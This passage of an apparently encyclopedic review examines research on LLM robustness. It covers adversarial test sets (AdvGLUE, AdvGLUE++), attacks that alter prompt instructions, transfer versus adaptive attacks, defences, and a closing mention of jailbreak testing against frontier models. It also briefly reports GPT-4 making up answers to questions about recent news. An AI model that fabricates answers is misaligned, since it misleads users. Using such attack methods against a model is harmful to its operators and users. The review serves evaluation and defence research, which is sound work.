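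Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended comparing two models item by item, because models tend to do badly on the same items and the comparison can cancel out that shared difficulty. The study's results table gives only totals, but these still limit the possible results of such a comparison. By a standard sign test, ChatGPT's lead on RTE would be statistically significant only if text-davinci-003 had correctly answered no more than two of the 20 items that ChatGPT missed.

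Other features of the data make the true uncertainty larger than the table suggests. Several AdvGLUE items can come from one GLUE item. For example, Boxin Wang and colleagues printed two altered versions of the same question about the population of the Dutch Republic. A model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the other, so the two give less information than two unrelated questions would. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in a score) on one reading test with many questions per passage.

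*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. ChatGPT's lead over text-davinci-003 would still be distinguishable from zero if the standard error for the full AdvGLUE comparison were 40% too small, but not if it were 60% too small.

### Inconsistencies in the published results

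The study's results table doesn't fully match the one on Microsoft's project page. The paper leaves out T0, which did worse than ChatGPT on everything except SST-2, but two of T0's scores seem to have stayed in the paper's table. On the project page, T0 scores 58.3 on Flipkart and 8.4 on DDXPlus, while Flan-T5 scores 58.8 and 6.3. In the paper, T0's two scores are in Flan-T5's row.

The project page also lists Flan-T5 and BLOOM at 49.7% on QNLI, where the paper has 50.0%. No whole number of errors out of 148 gives 49.7%, but 73 out of 147 does, so one item may have been missing from those runs. The researchers give a total of 2,089 test examples, but the test sets they list add up to 2,237. The difference is 148, the size of SST-2 or QNLI. Their introduction also compares Flan-T5 with RoBERTa-L, a model with no row in either table.

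These slips don't change ChatGPT's own scores. But the researchers also turned untidy answers into labels by hand, a step nobody outside the team can check, and the slips make that step harder to rely on.

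## What later experiments found

Other researchers soon tested models on both unaltered and altered items, which the 2023 study had not done, and some built new attacks.

### AdvGLUE with a baseline

Boxin Wang, who had led the work on AdvGLUE, used it again within months of the ChatGPT study. *DecodingTrust* (Boxin Wang, Weixin Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and its successor, GPT-4. GPT-3.5 averaged 67.4% on AdvGLUE's altered items, 11.8 points lower than on unaltered text. GPT-4 averaged 78.2%, a drop of 9.0 points. The top model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard at the time had dropped 26.9 points, from about 93% to 65.8%.

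GPT-3.5's average is close to ChatGPT's February 2023 score, so its baseline is a fair guide to the earlier result. GPT-3.5 got about 33% of the altered items wrong and 21% of the unaltered ones. So most of the errors that the ChatGPT study counted in its attack success rate would probably have occurred without any attack.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TrustLLM*, calculated the strict attack success rate (ASR). They tested 16 models on four of AdvGLUE's tasks. Jindong Wang was among the co-authors. These are some of their averages, in per cent:

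| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Strict ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 87.7 | 76.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
| ChatGPT | 74.6 | 60.8 | 28.2 |
| Koala-13B | 53.1 | 53.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.0 | 44.2 | 6.8 |

Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of all 16 models, but it got fewer than half of the unaltered items right. On MNLI it scored 25.2% both before and after the changes, with an ASR of zero, which is what would happen if it gave every item the same answer. Sun and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on altered items minus ASR, so that accuracy would count too, and Llama 2 7B still came fifth, three places above ChatGPT. The changes made many of Koala-13B's right answers wrong, but they also made about as many of its wrong answers right, so its accuracy hardly moved.

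ChatGPT's scores varied between studies. Two teams tested it on 121 MNLI items from AdvGLUE's public set, and it got 67.8% right in February 2023 but 33.1% in *TrustLLM*. The teams worded the question differently and may have tested different versions of the model. This 35-point gap is much larger than the 19 points ChatGPT lost on MNLI within *TrustLLM* when the items were altered, so it's risky to compare AdvGLUE scores from different papers.

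### New attacks on the same tasks

The word-level attacks in AdvGLUE had targeted BERT and RoBERTa, which are not much like a chatbot. Boxin Wang and colleagues built a new set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking three newer surrogates, the small open text-generating models Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. They then tested OpenAI's models on the resulting sentences. The first row below comes from adding the reported drops back to the scores.

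| Test items | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 79 | 87–88 |
| AdvGLUE | 67.4 | 78.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, built on StableVicuna-13B | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| AdvGLUE++, built on Vicuna-13B | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| AdvGLUE++, built on Alpaca-7B | 49.2 | 55.6 |

GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on every set, but its accuracy fell more on the items built on Alpaca-7B (32.0 points, against 29.9 for GPT-3.5) and on those built on StableVicuna-13B (24.3 points, against 19.4).

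Boxin Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on sentences designed to fool Alpaca-7B. Sentences made with SemAttack, which combines typos with substitutes drawn from word knowledge and context, had a success rate of 89.2%. That figure is a peak, since GPT-4 still got more than half of the Alpaca-7B items right. The team also reports that another method, BERT-ATTACK, transferred best to GPT-4, so the 89.2% may come from a single task.

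These results show why a good score on a static test is weak evidence of robustness. AdvGLUE measures how far a model shares the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-4 shared few of those weaknesses but many of Alpaca-7B's. AdvGLUE++ is also a static test, because nobody adjusted its sentences to GPT-4. An attacker who could try many versions of a sentence on GPT-4 and keep whichever worked would probably fool it more often than AdvGLUE++ does.

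Some of the drop may come from bad labels, however. On Quora question pairs (QQP), GPT-4 got 92.2% right in AdvGLUE and only 23.1% in the Alpaca-7B version, where guessing would give 50%. A model can score that far below chance if it shares the surrogate's mistakes, or if an attack changes the meaning of a question and makes the old label wrong. The annotators who checked the original AdvGLUE rejected many examples for the second reason.

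### Attacks on the instruction

A typo in the instruction can affect every test item that follows it, rather than just one item, as a typo in a film review does. In June 2023, Jindong Wang's group studied this problem in *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which left the test items unchanged and altered the instructions for eight tasks, including sentiment, translation and mathematics. The group first called the benchmark PromptBench, which is now the name of a broader software library for testing models (*PromptBench*, 2023).

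The team took the instructions that worked best for each model and ran seven attacks on them, producing 4,788 altered instructions across 13 datasets. Most of the attacks came from the earlier work on altered sentences. A new one imitated non-native speakers by writing instructions in six other languages and translating them into English. At least 85% of the human readers who checked the altered instructions found them acceptable.

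The measure is the performance drop rate:

$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{score with the altered instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}}$$

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop rate of 25%. The mean over the seven attacks was 21%.

| Change to the instruction | Methods | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | BERT-ATTACK, TextFooler | 33%, 31% |
| Translation from another language | the team's own | 22% |
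| Typos | TextBugger, DeepWordBug | 21%, 17% |
| Distraction | CheckList, StressTest | 12%, 11% |

The paper's introduction gives 39% for word substitution, which doesn't match its results. Adding three worked examples to the instruction reduced the average drop from about a third to 21%.

The drop in performance varied far more between models than between attacks. On average, Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its performance, Llama 2 13B lost 51%, ChatGPT lost 18% and GPT-4 lost 8%. But the test was easier for GPT-4. Attacking a model takes many rounds of questions, which Zhu and colleagues considered too expensive for GPT-4, so they reused the instructions that had worked against ChatGPT.

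The transfer results suggest how much it matters whether an attack is adaptive. When the attack targeted ChatGPT itself, ChatGPT's performance dropped by 18% on average. The most damaging instructions built on Flan-T5-large, Flan-UL2 or Vicuna-13B caused an average drop of only 3 to 6% over the seven attacks when tried on ChatGPT. A static test made from those instructions would have missed most of the problem. GPT-4's 8% drop is also a transfer result, so it can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 18%, which came from an adaptive attack.

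Ordinary rewording of the prompt seems to matter less. Boxin Wang and colleagues tried several task descriptions and system prompts on AdvGLUE and found no significant effect on the robustness of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The two findings are compatible because Wang's team tried a few sensible wordings, while the other team searched for wordings that hurt performance.

These tasks all have right answers, unlike most requests people make to chatbots. Sun and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a travel plan to Hawaii, and altered each in 11 ways. They measured how similar in meaning a model's replies were before and after the change. ChatGPT averaged 97.4% similarity, GPT-4 96.4% and the weakest model, Vicuna-7B, 88.8%. Substituting words and letters reduced similarity most, and grammatical errors reduced it least. However, similarity doesn't establish that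 a reply is good, and the team did not report how much replies vary when the request stays the same.

### The same out-of-distribution data again

Sun and colleagues also reused Flipkart and DDXPlus. ChatGPT had an F1 score of 90.3 on Flipkart and 83.0 on DDXPlus, up from 60.6 and 20.2 in February 2023. GPT-4 scored 95.2 and 89.5. Much of the gain probably comes from how the team set up the test.

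For Flipkart, the researchers drew 400 random reviews and gave the model each buyer's star rating along with the text. A five-star rating, for example, would let the model classify a review as positive with little need for the text. For DDXPlus, they asked the model to choose a diagnosis from a list, searched the reply for phrases such as "most likely diagnosis", and had people read the replies that matched nothing. A cautious reply could therefore count as correct if it named the right disease as the most likely, whereas the February prompt had required a one-word answer.

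The two studies probably calculated F1 differently as well. *TrustLLM* used micro F1, which equals accuracy when each item has one label. Random guessing among Flipkart's three labels would therefore score 33 on that measure, but the 2023 study lists it at 20.

A third team's results make it even harder to attribute the whole improvement to the models. April Yang, Jordan Tab and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 13B on 100 DDXPlus patients in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, and it got 21% right. A model of the same name and size scored 80.2 in *TrustLLM*. Differences in prompts and scoring can evidently change a DDXPlus result by more than the gap between ChatGPT's poor 2023 score and a respectable one.

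*TrustLLM* treated both datasets as unfamiliar because they appeared after 2021. That argument weakens with each new generation of models, even though earlier tests had leaked very little of either dataset.

Boxin Wang and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar text against a proper baseline. They rewrote film reviews from SST-2 in other styles, so that the same content appeared in familiar and unfamiliar forms. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.4% on the originals to 90.4% on tweets and 83.1% on the hardest biblical and Shakespearean versions. GPT-3.5 fell from 88.7% to 82.0% on tweets and 63.1% on the hardest biblical version. Unlike the Flipkart score, these drops show how much the change of style reduced accuracy, provided that the rewriting preserved the sentiment.

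Two later studies also tested how models respond to questions they cannot answer and tasks they cannot do. Boxin Wang and colleagues asked about news from 2023 and found that GPT-4 still made up some answers, but responded more cautiously when "I don't know" was an option, while GPT-3.5 did not. In *TrustLLM*, GPT-4 declined 80.5% of requests beyond its abilities, such as finding someone's latest tweet, and ChatGPT declined 69.7%.

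### Defences against both kinds of error

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a defence against altered text also helps with unfamiliar data, and vice versa. They tested two methods on the open models Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B.

The first method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), defends against altered text. The model looks for suspicious words, rewrites the input without them, answers, and checks its answer. The second, In-Context Rewriting (ICR), is for unfamiliar data. The model sees a few examples of familiar text and rewrites the input to resemble them. The team measured accuracy with and without each method on *PromptRobust*'s sentiment task, AdvGLUE++, 300 Flipkart reviews and the 100 DDXPlus patients.

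| Model | Method | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 70.7 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| | AHP | 61.5 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 13.5 |
| | ICR | 70.3 | 51.7 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 77.4 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 21.0 |
| | AHP | 58.3 | 42.8 | 80.5 | 19.5 |
| | ICR | 80.9 | 48.8 | 75.2 | 16.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | none | 80.2 | 49.6 | 80.7 | 37.0 |
| | AHP | 85.5 | 48.4 | 84.7 | 43.6 |
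| | ICR | 69.2 | 55.4 | 85.0 | 41.0 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for Llama 2 7B with ICR on DDXPlus, but the recall beside it is 16.0, and the two figures should be equal.)

Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness of one kind transferred little to the other. The table supports the slightly different conclusion that neither method worked reliably even for its intended purpose. AHP made both Llama models much worse on altered instructions, its intended use, and better on Flipkart. ICR lowered the Llama models' accuracy on Flipkart and raised the smaller one's on AdvGLUE++. One reason may be that the same model both rewrote the text and answered the question. The team noticed that when reviews were not openly negative, models often rewrote them in a more neutral or positive tone, which could easily change the answer. The team also rewrote AHP's prompts for unfamiliar data. On DDXPlus, this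 raised Mixtral's accuracy to 60%, but Llama 2 13B gained little, reaching 21.8%, and Llama 2 7B fell to 5.1%.

They also fitted a line for each model to see whether the two kinds of robustness rose together. The relationship was flat for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for Mixtral. Each line rests on three or four settings per dataset, and the researchers acknowledged that one poor result on *PromptRobust* had strongly influenced Llama 2 13B's negative slope. Because the three models differ in both size and design, these results can't establish whether either affects the relationship.

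### Models from 2025 and 2026

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on safety and reliability, using the older AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ test sets to measure adversarial robustness. It used 576 items from AdvGLUE, the same number as the 2023 study, and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++. According to its documentation, the score is the share of labels that a model predicts correctly. The averages below come from the published scores on five tasks. The commercial models in the table date from late 2025 or earlier, and several are the smaller, cheaper versions.

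| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 |

ChatGPT averaged about 70% on the same five tasks in February 2023, so GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 appear to be hardly any better. That is hard to believe, because they are much more capable in other ways. The studies used different prompts, and Deniz and colleagues didn't test the models on unaltered text, so the scores again combine errors caused by the alterations with errors the models would have made anyway. They describe AdvGLUE as "clean conditions" and AdvGLUE++ as the perturbed version, but both sets consist of altered or deliberately difficult text. The AdvGLUE scores could also be too high if the public items leaked into the models' training data.

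The AdvGLUE++ scores give more reason to suspect the labels. On RTE, where guessing would give 50%, all 20 models with detailed results scored between 42% and 58%, although the same models scored between 78% and 96% on AdvGLUE's version of the task. Strong and weak models would be unlikely to all score near chance if the items had clear answers. A human check of a few hundred items would show whether the labels are reliable.

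One of the paper's main findings also needs careful interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.9 on the two adversarial tests, but a version that DeepSeek had distilled (trained on the outputs of its larger reasoning model, R1) averaged 2.6. Deniz and colleagues attribute the drop to training that left the model oversensitive to small changes in its input. But guessing would score about 47 on these tasks, so a model that was merely easy to confuse should not score near zero. More likely, most of its replies contained no usable label, because models of this type write out long reasoning first and the test cut replies off at 2,048 tokens (pieces of words).

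*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025), a smaller study, compared the basic and chat versions of Llama 2 on GLUE and AdvGLUE++. The chat versions, which have had instruction tuning, generally lost more accuracy under attack, contrary to the 2023 paper's suggestion that instruction tuning makes models more robust. The 13-billion-parameter models also generally lost more than the 7-billion ones. Zhu and colleagues had found the reverse on both counts when they altered instructions instead of test items. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring robustness by lost accuracy, because a model that starts near chance has little to lose. Asante and colleagues suggest that chat models comply with the attacks because they follow instructions so readily, but this does not explain errors on test items that contain no instructions, such as a misspelt film review.

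Static tests have also become less informative in other areas. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried to get harmful answers from Anthropic's leading models. Disguising requests in fixed ways almost always failed, while adaptive attacks still succeeded. The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published AdvGLUE or AdvGLUE++ scores.
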